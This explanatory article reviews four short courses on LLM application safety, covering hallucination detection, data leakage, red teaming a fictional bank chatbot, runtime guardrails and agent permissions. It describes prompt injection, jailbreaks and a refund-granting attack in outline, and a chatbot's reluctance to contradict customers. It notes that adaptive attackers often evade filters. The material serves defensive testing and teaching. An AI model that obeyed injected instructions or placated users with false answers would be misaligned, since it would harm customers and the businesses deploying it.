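# DeepLearning.AI's short courses on the quality and safety of LLM applications

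## What the courses are and who makes them

DeepLearning.AI is an education company that teaches people to build software with artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Andrew Ng founded it in 2017, after leading the Google Brain research team and co-founding Coursera, a marketplace for online courses. According to Ng's website, the company offers more than 150 programs, from professional certificates to short courses of about an hour, and technology companies help make them.

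Four of these short courses deal with what goes wrong in products that run on a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from text and produces text in reply to a prompt. DeepLearning.AI made the first, *Quality and Safety for LLM Applications* (2023), with WhyLabs, a Seattle startup that sold monitoring software for AI products. It then made *Red Teaming LLM Applications* (2024) with Giskard, which makes tools for testing AI models, followed by *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails* (2024) with the startup Guardrails AI. The latest is *Governing AI Agents* (2025), made with the data-platform company Databricks.

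The format varies little. Ng introduces the course and its instructor, and an employee of the partner company then teaches it using the partner's tools, in videos that run from under a minute to almost half an hour. Most videos come with a notebook, a browser page that alternates explanations with Python code the learner can run and change. Learners can also download the notebooks and upload their own files, as the help page *Quick Guide & Tips* explains, so a developer could in principle try a lesson's code on records from a real product. The videos are free. In *Introducing DeepLearning.AI Pro*, Ng (2025) announced a paid membership that adds the hands-on labs, practice questions and certificates.

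### A bank's chatbot

A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions from its internal documents will probably pay for access to a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rather than train its own. Its developers will then write software around the model. The result is an LLM application, a product with its own instructions, documents, tools and users, in which the model is one component.

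When a customer asks what it costs to pay off a mortgage early, the software searches the bank's documents for passages about early repayment. It then assembles a prompt from the developers' instructions, those passages and the customer's question, and the model answers from that prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With RAG, the bank can change a fee by editing a document, without retraining the model.

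The model's answer may still include a 2% fee that appears in none of the passages. This is a hallucination, a fluent output that is false or has no support in the source material. The search may also turn up a memo with another customer's name and balance, and the answer may include them. This is data leakage, in which private or confidential information appears in prompts or responses where it should not. Data also leaks when a customer types a card number into the chat and the bank's software forwards it to the outside company that runs the model.

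Other failures happen only when someone attacks the software. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that tries to replace the developer's instructions, such as a customer's message telling the model to disregard the bank's rules and promise a refund. The text can also be hidden in a document that the software retrieves. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a response that the model is supposed to refuse, such as a guide to forging payslips for a loan application. The two overlap, and the courses do not always distinguish them. In the introduction to the WhyLabs course, transcribed in *Quick Guide & Tips*, "prompt injection" means a prompt that tries to get a response the model should refuse, which most people would call a jailbreak.

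Before launch, the bank can have people attack the chatbot to find its weaknesses before others do, which is called red teaming. Thousands of test answers are too many for people to read, so the bank can give them to a second LLM, called an LLM judge, with instructions for marking them. While the chatbot is in use, the bank can add guardrails, which are checks that can block or change the model's inputs or outputs. The simplest example in the introduction to *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails* is a pattern match for phone numbers and email addresses, which stops an answer containing them before the customer reads it.

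If the bank also lets the chatbot look up accounts or issue refunds, it has built an agent, an LLM application that takes actions through tools. Mistakes are then more serious, because an agent can actually send the money, while a chatbot that wrongly promises a refund causes embarrassment and perhaps a legal dispute.

All of these are questions of application-level safety, which people assess and ensure for a particular product and its use. Model-level safety concerns the trained model itself, in any product, such as whether it would help a stranger make a weapon or deceive the people testing it. The bank depends on both but directly controls only the application. Even a model that did very well in its developer's tests can still quote last year's fee if nobody has deleted the old price list.

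Shreya Rajpal, the chief executive of Guardrails AI, teaches its course, *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails*. Rajpal says that better prompts, further training, RAG and training on human ratings of a model's answers have all helped, but that none of them makes the output fully predictable. Clients in healthcare, government and finance need more consistency than a model alone can give, so Rajpal argues for extra checks. The Giskard course, *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, starts from a similar gap, as the first topic listed on its course page is the difference between benchmarking a model and testing an application.

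### The four courses

The release dates and aims in the table come from the platform's own course data.

| Course | Released | Partner | Instructor | Length | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quality and Safety for LLM Applications* | 15 November 2023 | WhyLabs | Bernease Herman | 1 h 59 min | Evaluate the safety and security of LLM applications, and monitor them |
| *Red Teaming LLM Applications* | 3 April 2024 | Giskard | Matteo Dora, Luca Martial | 1 h 19 min | Identify and evaluate vulnerabilities in LLM applications |
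| *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails* | 13 November 2024 | Guardrails AI | Shreya Rajpal | 1 h 32 min | Move LLM applications beyond proof of concept and into production |
| *Governing AI Agents* | 22 October 2025 | Databricks | Amber Roberts | 1 h 30 min | Build data governance into an agent's workflow so that it handles data safely and accurately |

The length given for the Databricks course includes a ten-minute quiz, while the other three lengths count only the lessons. Without the quiz, the Databricks course is about as long as Giskard's. The first three courses have five, five and seven lessons with notebooks. The page for the Databricks course, *Governing AI Agents*, lists no code examples, and the course's three "labs" are videos of work in Databricks. All four courses have the level "Beginner", and a developer with basic Python should be able to follow them.

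The catalogue lists the first three courses under the topic "AI Safety", next to labels such as "Chatbots", "Prompt Engineering" and "Evaluation and Monitoring". Here "AI Safety" covers chatbots that invent facts, leak personal data or obey the wrong person. In research on advanced AI, the term usually covers model-level questions, including whether people could lose control of very capable systems. The Databricks course is labelled only "Agents", but it covers much the same risks as the other three. Those described on its course page include agents exposing personal information, modifying sensitive records or acting outside their intended scope.

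### What each side gains

*How We Decide What Courses to Teach*, Ng's July 2026 letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *The Batch*, ranks the company's priorities as "Learners first, Partners second, Ourselves last." The staff first decide which topics matter, drawing on outside experts, their own practical experience and data on how widely developers use various tools. Then they look for a partner company that knows the topic well. According to *Give your team AI skills you can trust*, DeepLearning.AI's page for business customers, it controls instructional design and quality, while the partner's engineers and researchers contribute their knowledge of current practice.

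DeepLearning.AI gets expertise that it would struggle to hire for every topic. In an earlier letter, *The World Needs High-Quality AI Education More Than Ever*, Ng says that many of the topics would be difficult to teach well without the partners. DeepLearning.AI also gets a steady supply of new courses for the catalogue it sells to members and employers. The partner gets a valuable audience of developers who are choosing tools and who spend an hour or two learning to use the partner's.

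Ng wrote in the earlier letter that quite a few companies had offered to pay for a course and that DeepLearning.AI had always refused. He repeated in the 2026 letter that it has "never accepted payment from any partner to create a course." Outsiders can't easily check these claims, which Ng makes about his own company, but they are specific enough that a former partner could contradict them.

Refusing payment does not remove the partner's interest in what the course teaches. A company that sells guardrails would like developers to conclude that they need them. Ng responds by comparing the courses to driving lessons, in which a learner has to practise in some car but can afterwards drive any car. The analogy fits some courses better than others. A developer who learns from Rajpal to check a chatbot's answer against the retrieved documents can write that check without Rajpal's software. The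 Databricks course, *Governing AI Agents*, is harder to separate from its vendor. Four of the six skills listed on its course page involve Databricks by name or MLflow, an open-source tool that Databricks created. Its instructor is a staff technical marketing manager at the company, although Ng has said he prefers partners who want to do more than put out marketing materials. A job title is weak evidence about the quality of a lesson, but this one, like the list of skills, suggests that the course is closely tied to Databricks.

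### Ng's stake in WhyLabs

There was a second tie with WhyLabs. In the introduction to the first course, Ng says that the company is a portfolio company of AI Fund, according to the transcript in *Quick Guide & Tips*. Ng founded AI Fund, a venture studio, which helps found companies as well as investing in them. It reports backing of more than $370 million. AI Fund's *WhyLabs* page confirms the connection, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reports that the fund co-led a $10 million investment round in 2021 that valued WhyLabs at $37 million.

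WhyLabs is the only one of the four partners in which AI Fund has a known stake. *Lowenstein Represents Zetta Venture Partners in Seed Funding Round in Guardrails AI*, a notice by the law firm that acted for the lead investor in that $7.5 million round, does not list AI Fund among the investors. Combessie (2022), in *Giskard closes its first financing round to expand Enterprise offering*, does not list it among Giskard's backers. Neither does Giskard's later summary, which adds €3 million from the European Commission and a €3 million grant from the French public bank Bpifrance. Neither company's list is complete (Giskard mentions "notable angel investors" and identifies only one, by job), so a small or indirect holding remains possible. The Databricks course page discloses no tie to the fund. Ng writes in the 2026 letter that DeepLearning.AI always tries to disclose such relationships, and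 gives the example of sitting on the board of Amazon, another course partner.

Ng had a conflict of interest when the course came out, which he disclosed in the opening video. He stood to gain if WhyLabs did well, and the course teaches developers to use WhyLabs's packages. This does not make the lessons wrong. The packages are open source, and learners can run the notebooks to see how well a detector separates good answers from bad ones. Ng's stake could have had more influence on the choice of partner and on which rival products the course leaves out, but three other companies got the same kind of course without, as far as anyone can tell, any money from AI Fund. Every partner has something to sell, and that probably shapes the four courses more than Ng's investment shaped one of them.

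WhyLabs's founders now work at Apple, the company has announced that it is discontinuing operations, and it has released its platform as open source, according to GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition*. According to a European Commission notice, Apple acquired a non-exclusive licence to WhyLabs's intellectual property and the right to hire certain employees. The course may once have benefited WhyLabs or AI Fund commercially, but a learner who takes it today is no longer a sales prospect. The course's value now depends on its methods and on code that no longer has a company supporting it.

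### How many people take them

There are few public figures on how many people take the courses. In June 2026 the Coursera page for *Red Teaming LLM Applications* showed 4,164 enrolments and an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. Only 59 people, about one in seventy of those enrolled, had left a review, and none gave fewer than four stars. The page does not show how many people completed the course.

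A bigger gap in Coursera's count is that it leaves out DeepLearning.AI's own platform, which offers the same course and is where the company sends its newsletter readers. Enrolments there could be several times higher. DeepLearning.AI's business page gives a total of more than 10 million learners for the whole catalogue, including Ng's famous introductions to machine learning, so only a small part of that total should be credited to the four short courses on chatbot failures. A few thousand enrolments is a safe minimum for the Giskard course.

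## November 2023: measuring a chatbot's failures with WhyLabs

Bernease Herman, a data scientist at WhyLabs, teaches the first of the four courses. She shows how to give each conversation a score for each kind of failure, so that a developer can sort thousands of conversations by score, read the worst ones and see whether the average changes from week to week.

### LangKit and whylogs

The notebooks use two of WhyLabs's open-source packages. One of them, LangKit, calculates the metrics. WhyLabs released it on 14 June 2023, five months before the course, according to SiliconANGLE's *WhyLabs releases open-source LangKit toolkit for monitoring large language models* (2023). In VentureBeat's *WhyLabs launches LangKit to make large language models safe and responsible*, the company's chief executive, Alessya Visnjic, says that customers already used LangKit's metrics. They include reading difficulty,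 sentiment, toxicity, matches with text patterns and similarity to known attacks, according to the blogger cbarkinozer's notes on the course, *Quality and Security in Large Language Models Applications*.

The other package, whylogs, records the results in a profile, which is a statistical summary of a dataset. BigDATAwire (2022) traces the technique to Apache DataSketches, software that Yahoo designed to analyse web logs. It estimates the statistics of very large datasets from compact summaries. A bank could keep one profile a day, with the number of responses that contained a phone number and the spread of toxicity scores. If refusals doubled on Tuesday, the profiles would show the increase, but someone would have to read Tuesday's conversations to find out why.

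### Hallucinations

The notes count both incorrect and irrelevant answers as hallucinations and describe two ways to look for them. The first compares the response with the prompt to check whether it is relevant. This can't catch the bank's invented 2% fee, which is relevant to a question about early repayment. The second compares several responses to the same prompt with one another.

Both need a way to measure how similar two texts are. BLEU, which researchers developed for scoring machine translation, counts shared words. "The cat lay on the rug" has six words, and four of them ("the" twice, "cat" and "on") also occur in "the cat sat on the mat":

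$$p_1 = \frac{\text{matching words}}{\text{words in the text}} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

The full score also counts matching sequences of two, three and four words. It averages the four fractions geometrically and multiplies the result by a penalty $B$ for texts that are too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The two cat sentences share no sequence of three words, so their full score is zero, although they describe nearly the same scene.

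BERTScore deals with this by comparing meanings. A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The software then finds the most similar token in the other text and averages these best matches. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and another with tokens $y_j$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, \text{sim}(x_i, y_j)$$

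The usual version repeats the calculation in the other direction and combines the two averages. "Rug" now gets credit for resembling "mat", but "the fee is 2%" also closely resembles "the fee is 3%", even though the difference matters to a customer.

For the self-consistency check, suppose the bank's software asks the model each question three times and accepts the first answer if its average similarity to the other two is at least 0.7. For a question about early repayment, the similarities are 0.92 and 0.88, which average 0.90, so the answer passes. For a question about the history of a small branch, they are 0.55 and 0.41, which average 0.48, so the answer fails. This is reasonable if the model is making up a different history each time.

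If an old price list is still among the bank's documents, the model may quote last year's fee all three times. The similarities would be close to 1, and the wrong answer would pass. The check can also fail good answers, because a customer who asks for ideas on saving for a deposit could get three sensible replies that have little in common.

### Where the self-check came from

The method comes from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that a model which has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while invented details will vary from one answer to the next. To test this, they had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. They then generated 20 more versions of each passage and tried five ways of comparing a sentence with them. The BERTScore version gives sentence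 $r_i$ a hallucination score of

$$S(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k \, \text{BERTScore}(r_i, s_k^n)$$

where $s_k^n$ is sentence $k$ of sample $n$, and $N$ is 20. A sentence with a close match in every sample scores near 0.

| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences (AUC-PR) | Correlation with human ratings of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | – |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities | 83.2 | 57.0 |
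| BERTScore | 82.0 | 58.2 |
| Generated quiz questions | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Rarest word in the samples | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 74.1 |
| Asking an LLM whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 78.3 |

A detector's AUC-PR is higher when it finds more of the inaccurate sentences and raises fewer false alarms. Guessing scores 73 because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The check worked, but how well it worked depended heavily on the method of comparison. BERTScore was slightly worse at finding inaccurate sentences than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words. The two best methods test for support or contradiction rather than resemblance, so they have a better chance of detecting that 2% and 3% can't both be right.

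Generating twenty extra responses for every answer would be expensive. Manakul and colleagues found that four worked nearly as well, with a correlation of 76.5 for the best method. They got a larger improvement, to 85.9, by comparing each passage with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. A bank can similarly check answers against its own documents, and the Guardrails AI course teaches how.

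### What later research found

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are. They asked nine models of different sizes trivia and science questions, then generated 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that recurred every time. If this continues, a growing share of the errors in better models will be ones the self-check can't detect.

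They also tested a detector that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out those meanings are. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On one model's science answers, the detector scored 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for repeated ones. The low score for repeated errors is less surprising given that the researchers defined them as errors with no spread in meaning.

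A second model can help catch errors that the first keeps repeating. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating one. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a method called SAC3 that rephrases the question and also puts it to another model. This would not catch the error caused by the bank's old price list, since both models would read the same document.

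Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness. Across 16 models, they compared average detector scores for right and wrong answers, and for answers that did or did not change when the prompt changed. The conclusion seems too strong for their version of SelfCheckGPT, which separated right from wrong answers on two of the three main benchmarks. On the third, TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and most wrong answers stayed the same when the prompt changed.

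The results are weaker for chatbots like the bank's. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, one of which tests retrieval-augmented generation. On that dataset, the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of about 0.54 for three of the four main models, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance, and 0.70 for the fourth. The contradiction version did better, at 0.61 to 0.71. These were fairly small open models, and a bank using a leading model might get different results.

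Simple word overlap sometimes does as well as SelfCheckGPT. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an overlap check scored 0.84 on short trivia answers from one small model, against 0.72 for the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT. On another model the scores were 0.87 and 0.86. Each test included at most 12 correct answers, so the differences could easily be chance. Overlap is less useful for grading answers against a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE, another overlap measure, with human judgments of 200 answers. ROUGE missed many hallucinations that people caught, and an LLM judge agreed with people more often than ROUGE did.

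Detection is still necessary with better models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 59% of the time. At that rate, a model that got 60 of 100 questions right would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times. The test measures what a model knows without consulting documents, so the bank's chatbot should do better on fees. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but it has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not directly comparable.

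### Data leakage and toxicity

Besides leaks of private data in prompts and in responses, the notes list a third kind of leakage, in which test questions get into a model's training data. This inflates the model's test scores but does not expose customers' private data.

LangKit uses text patterns to look for private data. A pattern for card numbers might match any 16 digits, with or without spaces. Patterns are fast and work well for data with a fixed format. But they don't identify whose data it is, so a pattern for phone numbers will match the bank's own helpline. They also miss a number that a customer spells out in words.

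Names have no fixed format, so the course adds entity recognition. A model trained on labelled text marks which words name people, organisations or places. It can recognise "Rose" as a customer in one sentence and a flower in another, though it will make mistakes, especially with unusual names. The developer still has to decide which entities matter, because a response that names the head of the bank is probably harmless, but one that names another account holder leaks private information.

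The same lesson covers toxicity. A list of banned words will catch swearing, but it would miss a chatbot telling a customer that people from their neighbourhood needn't bother applying for a loan, because that sentence contains no banned words. The course therefore uses an implicit toxicity model, which classifies the meaning of the whole text. In the introduction, transcribed in *Quick Guide & Tips*, Herman presents this as a way to detect prompt injections too, since a prompt that asks for help in causing harm may contain no offensive words.

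### Refusals and prompt injections

A chatbot's refusal often means that someone has asked for something they shouldn't, so the course treats refusals as a possible sign of attacks. The simplest detector in cbarkinozer's notes searches responses for "Sorry" or "I can't". It would wrongly flag "Sorry to hear that your card was stolen" and miss "I'm unable to help with that." LangKit can also measure how similar a response is to known refusals, which should catch more variants. Neither method detects successful attacks, which are the most serious, because they produce no refusal.

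To find those, the developer has to examine the prompts. The notes include a filter for prompts of more than 250 characters, presumably because many attacks wrap the request in a long story. So do many complaints about mortgages. A better method compares each prompt with a list of known attacks. The software converts the prompt $p$ and every attack $a$ on the list $A$ into lists of numbers, $v_p$ and $v_a$, and keeps the highest similarity:

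$$\text{score}(p) = \max_{a \in A} \frac{v_p \cdot v_a}{\lVert v_p \rVert \, \lVert v_a \rVert}$$

A reworded version of an old attack should score high, but a new kind of attack may not, so somebody has to keep adding to the list.

The course's introduction uses "prompt injection" to mean a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, so a learner could easily check only the user's messages. That check would miss instructions hidden in a retrieved document, so the bank would need to run the same comparison on the retrieved passages.

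### Passive and active monitoring

In the final full lesson, Herman uses these measures in two ways. Passive monitoring means examining records after the conversations are over. A developer might notice that messages became more similar to known attacks over the weekend, read those conversations and change the chatbot's instructions. Active monitoring checks each message as it arrives, so the application can block it. This can stop a leak before the customer sees it, but each check delays the reply, and a false alarm interrupts a legitimate conversation.

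False alarms are a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages:

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 0.05 \times 99{,}900 = 4{,}995 \text{ false alarms}$$

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, because ordinary messages outnumber attacks 999 to 1. If the bank blocks every flagged message, it stops 95 attacks but also turns away 4,995 ordinary messages. If staff review the alarms afterwards at a minute each, they need about 85 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary message in a thousand.

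One remedy is to send flagged messages to a slower, more thorough check. If that check keeps 90% of the attacks and 5% of the false alarms, about 86 attacks and 250 ordinary messages remain, so roughly one alarm in four is real. This assumes, optimistically, that the two checks' errors are unrelated. Both could easily flag a bank employee's question about how to recognise a scam.

### What happened to WhyLabs and its tools

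WhyLabs made its monitoring platform open source on 23 January 2025, fourteen months after the course came out. Existing customers could use the hosted version until 9 March, according to the company's documentation. The European Commission dates Apple's deal with WhyLabs to 24 January, and GeekWire infers that the two companies agreed to it in 2024. AI Fund lists WhyLabs as acquired in 2025, but "acquired" may be too strong for a licence and the right to hire staff. Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, describes the arrangement as a deal to hire employees.

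The code for LangKit, whylogs and the platform was still on WhyLabs' GitHub page in June 2026. Anyone can run the platform on their own servers, though some of its dashboards need a paid licence for Highcharts, a charting library. The WhyLabs team accepts no outside contributions to the platform and makes no changes on request, so a company that finds a bug has to fix it in its own copy.

The notebooks are probably still usable. In January 2026, DeepLearning.AI's course data for *Quality and Safety for LLM Applications* listed all five notebooks and did not mark the course as under maintenance. In May 2026, Coursera was still offering the course as a hands-on project in a cloud environment, so learners don't have to install old packages. Neither listing proves that all the code runs. The passive monitoring lesson shows screens from WhyLabs's platform, and to reproduce them, a learner now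 has to set up the platform first.

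## From April 2024: testing by attack, guardrails and control of agents

WhyLabs's course teaches developers to measure conversations that customers are having or have already had. In Giskard's course, *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, developers provoke failures before launch. Matteo Dora, a safety researcher at Giskard, and Luca Martial, its product lead, start by pointing out that a model's benchmark scores do not show that an application is safe. Most benchmarks measure performance, according to cbarkinozer's notes on the course. They also test the model on its own, without application-specific information such as the bank's price list.

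### Four failures at a fictional bank

Dora and Martial ask learners to think about what could go wrong at ZephyrBank, a fictional bank with a RAG chatbot. The notes describe four scenarios:

| Failure | What happens | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A customer posts screenshots of stereotyped answers, which damages the bank's reputation | Bias in the model, or faulty documents |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | A competitor copies the chatbot's instructions, or a criminal learns about the bank's systems | Confidential material in the documents or instructions |
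| Service disruption | A former employee overloads the chatbot and leaves the bank with a huge bill | Too many requests, or very long ones |
| Hallucination | A customer opens an account to get a high interest rate that does not exist | Poor retrieval, documents that the model misreads, or its reluctance to contradict customers |

The bank can deal with some of these without changing the model, for example by removing confidential files from the chatbot's documents or limiting the length of messages. Bias is harder to find because each answer may look harmless on its own. Learners compare the chatbot's advice for mothers with its advice for fathers, and a difference may reveal a stereotype.

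### From manual attacks to LLM judges

Every test in the course has the same three steps. The tester produces an input that might cause a failure, collects the application's reply and judges whether it failed. Learners first do this by hand, partly on a chatbot that should discuss only Mozart. A learner's outline of *Red Teaming LLM Applications* lists five types of attack: exploiting text completion, biased prompts, direct prompt injection, grey box prompt attacks and prompt probing. ("Grey box" means that the attacker knows something about how the application works.)

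Manual testing is slow, and the bank would have to repeat it whenever it changed the chatbot. Learners therefore write code that sends a library of known injection prompts to the chatbot and searches each reply for a phrase that indicates success. Because replies vary, the notes recommend trying each prompt several times. Like LangKit's list of known attacks, the library can miss new ones, and the phrase search works only for failures with predictable wording, which biased answers lack.

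The next lesson uses an LLM for the first and third steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, writes five questions meant to draw out gender bias. The chatbot answers them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then, as an LLM judge, marks each answer safe or unsafe. Because one model does both jobs, a stereotype it doesn't recognise will probably be missing from its questions and go unnoticed in the chatbot's answers.

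Giskard's *LLM Vulnerabilities* justifies using LLM judges by arguing that evaluating text is generally easier than producing it. This is plausible for bias, but a judge that hasn't seen the price list can't tell whether a 2% fee is correct. One of Giskard's detectors partly avoids this problem by asking pairs of questions with contradictory assumptions. For example, it might ask the bank's chatbot why the early repayment fee is so high and why there is no such fee. A chatbot that accepts both assumptions must be wrong at least once. However, like WhyLabs's self-consistency check, this detector would miss an outdated fee that the chatbot quotes every time.

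Giskard's scanner automates all three steps. The developer supplies the application's name, a description of what it does, and a Python function that passes it questions and returns its replies. According to Giskard's *LLM scan*, the scanner uses the name and description to generate tests for that business. Unless the developer hosts the judging model, the scanner also sends the name, the description, any sample data and the application's replies to the company that runs the model. A bank should therefore test with invented customers. The developer can turn the failures the scanner reports into a set of tests to rerun after each change.

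In the closing case, learners get an online bookshop's bot to grant a refund that it should refuse.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the bank runs 50 independent probes and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 50 clean replies only 5% of the time:

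$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

The chatbot could therefore fail in up to 5.8% of similar conversations. The true rate may be much lower, but 50 probes are too few to show it. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 clean probes. If the judge misses one failure in five, the limit after 50 apparently clean probes rises to about 7.3%.

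The calculation also assumes that the probes resemble the conversations the chatbot will have in use. This can be roughly true for ordinary customers if the bank draws its test questions from those customers have really asked. But attackers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so a low failure rate on typical questions is weak evidence of how the chatbot will handle attacks. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 has an 87% chance of at least one success, and can then tell others what worked.

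Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, the documentation for its current scanner, warns, "A clean run is not a certificate." It also says that the judge can miss real failures or flag false ones, and tells developers to read the failures before acting on them. A clean scan is still useful, especially when the same tests found failures before the latest fix.

### Giskard's library since the course

Giskard has since rebuilt its library from scratch for agents. The company's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* describes version 3, whose new scanner replaces version 2's LLM scanner. Giskard does not plan to bring back the automatic scan for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as those that score loan applications.

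The new scanner can test whole conversations, which is its biggest improvement for chatbots. The course's code resets the chatbot before each question in a scan, so the scan can't find failures that take several messages to develop. For each failed test, the new scanner's report includes the full conversation and the judge's verdict. An LLM writes new tests for every scan, so to compare two versions of a chatbot, a developer has to save the tests from the first scan and rerun them on the second version.

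The course's notebooks use version 2 commands. A developer who runs that code with the latest version of the library will probably get errors, and will have to install version 2 or rewrite the code. Both versions use the same loop of input, reply and judgment, so the lessons are less outdated than the code.

### Guardrails for a pizzeria

In *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails*, released in November 2024, Shreya Rajpal teaches developers to check each message while a chatbot is running, because testing before launch can't stop a bad answer from reaching a customer. The example is a RAG chatbot that answers questions about the menu, deliveries and customer accounts of a fictional pizzeria, Alfredo's Pizza Cafe.

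The basic component is a validator, a function that checks an input or output against a rule and passes or fails it. A guard contains one or more validators and runs before the model, after it or both. The developer chooses how the guard responds to a failure. It can raise an error, which stops the message, or replace the message with a prepared reply so that the conversation can continue.

The first validator that learners build searches for the word "colosseum", because the pizzeria has a confidential plan named Project Colosseum. According to cbarkinozer's notes on *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails*, the input guard also checks the developer's instructions to the chatbot, which mention the project. Learners have to delete that mention, or the guard will block every message. The rule would also block a question about the Colosseum in Rome but allow one about "the secret plan".

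The simplest validator for personal data is a pattern match like LangKit's. In the demonstration, a customer gives a name and phone number, which stay in the chatbot's message history, and the retrieved documents contain details about the pizzeria's staff. A guard on the output could hide these details from the reader, but the software would already have sent them to the company that runs the model. To prevent that, the developer has to remove them from the customer's message and the retrieved text before the model receives either.

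Other validators keep the chatbot on approved topics and stop it from mentioning competitors. The competitor in the example, Pizza by Alfredo, has a name so similar to the pizzeria's that a careless rule could easily block both. The course page for *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails* describes a competitor check that combines exact matching with entity recognition and a similarity threshold. Learners can get ready-made validators like this from the Guardrails Hub, an online collection that Guardrails AI runs.

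### Checking answers against documents

Natural language inference (NLI) is a better way to find hallucinations in the pizzeria chatbot's answers than comparing several answers with one another. *Checking for hallucinations with natural language inference* explains that an NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to support the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. In the course, the premise is a passage from the pizzeria's documents and the hypothesis is a sentence from the chatbot's answer.

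The validator in the notes works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence, it finds up to five passages with a similarity score above 0.8.
3. It pools those passages and runs the NLI model on each sentence with one passage at a time.
4. It fails the whole answer if any sentence has no passage that supports it.

The validator tests whether the documents support an answer. Given the source "The sun rises in the east and sets in the west", it passes the sentence "The sun sets in the west" and fails "The sun sets in the east". It also fails "The sun is a star", which is true but not stated in the source.

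That is usually what a bank wants. The check should catch the invented 2% fee, since no passage contains it. It would still pass a fee from the old price list, because a document supports that answer.

The course's version is also likely to reject a lot of good answers. A sentence that combines facts from two documents can fail because neither document supports all of it. A short sentence and a long passage can easily have a similarity below 0.8 even when the passage contains the answer. "Happy to help!" will probably fail too, as no price list supports it. Errors also accumulate over a long answer. If the NLI model wrongly rejects 3% of supported sentences, and its errors are independent, the proportion of correct eight-sentence answers that fail is

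$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 0.22$$

The check would keep more than one in five correct answers from reaching the customer. A developer could reduce these errors by checking only sentences that make factual claims, and by giving the NLI model several passages together. Both changes need testing on real questions, because a more lenient check will also let more hallucinations through.

Validators work best against accidental failures, such as an invented ingredient or a stray phone number. In research from 2025 and 2026, attackers who could adapt to a filter often got past it, even when it had done well against a fixed set of attacks. The damage may be small if a chatbot can only talk about pizza, but a bank that gives its chatbot access to accounts should assume that some attacks will get through and limit what the chatbot can reach.

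### What an agent may access

*Governing AI Agents*, the Databricks course released in October 2025, is about those limits. Amber Roberts divides agent governance into four "pillars", which the course page lists as lifecycle management, risk management, security and observability. Learners apply them to an agent that answers questions about a fictional company's staff. The agent should be able to describe how salaries vary between departments without revealing what an employee named John Smith earns.

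In *Lab 1*, the agent first gets its own service principal, Databricks' term for an account used by software. The account's permissions are separate from those of the person who built the agent. Learners add the account to a group for developers, so that it inherits the group's permissions. They also label each table by sensitivity, from public to restricted, without changing the data.

Learners then create a view, a saved query that presents selected data as if it were a table. The view replaces employee numbers with anonymous ones and reduces hiring dates to years, since a colleague might recognise someone from an exact date. It keeps salaries, bonuses and performance ratings, but leaves out names, contact details and the entire legal department. Learners also mask the social security numbers in the original table. Roberts explains that someone with direct access to the table could bypass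 the view, whereas the mask applies to every query. Managers can see the last four digits, while developers see only a placeholder.

Finally, learners write one function that returns performance figures for each department and another that returns pay figures. The agent can access the data only through these functions, which leave an audit trail. Permissions like these have a big advantage over filters because they don't depend on recognising an attack. For example, an agent that can't retrieve social security numbers can't reveal them, however a question is worded.

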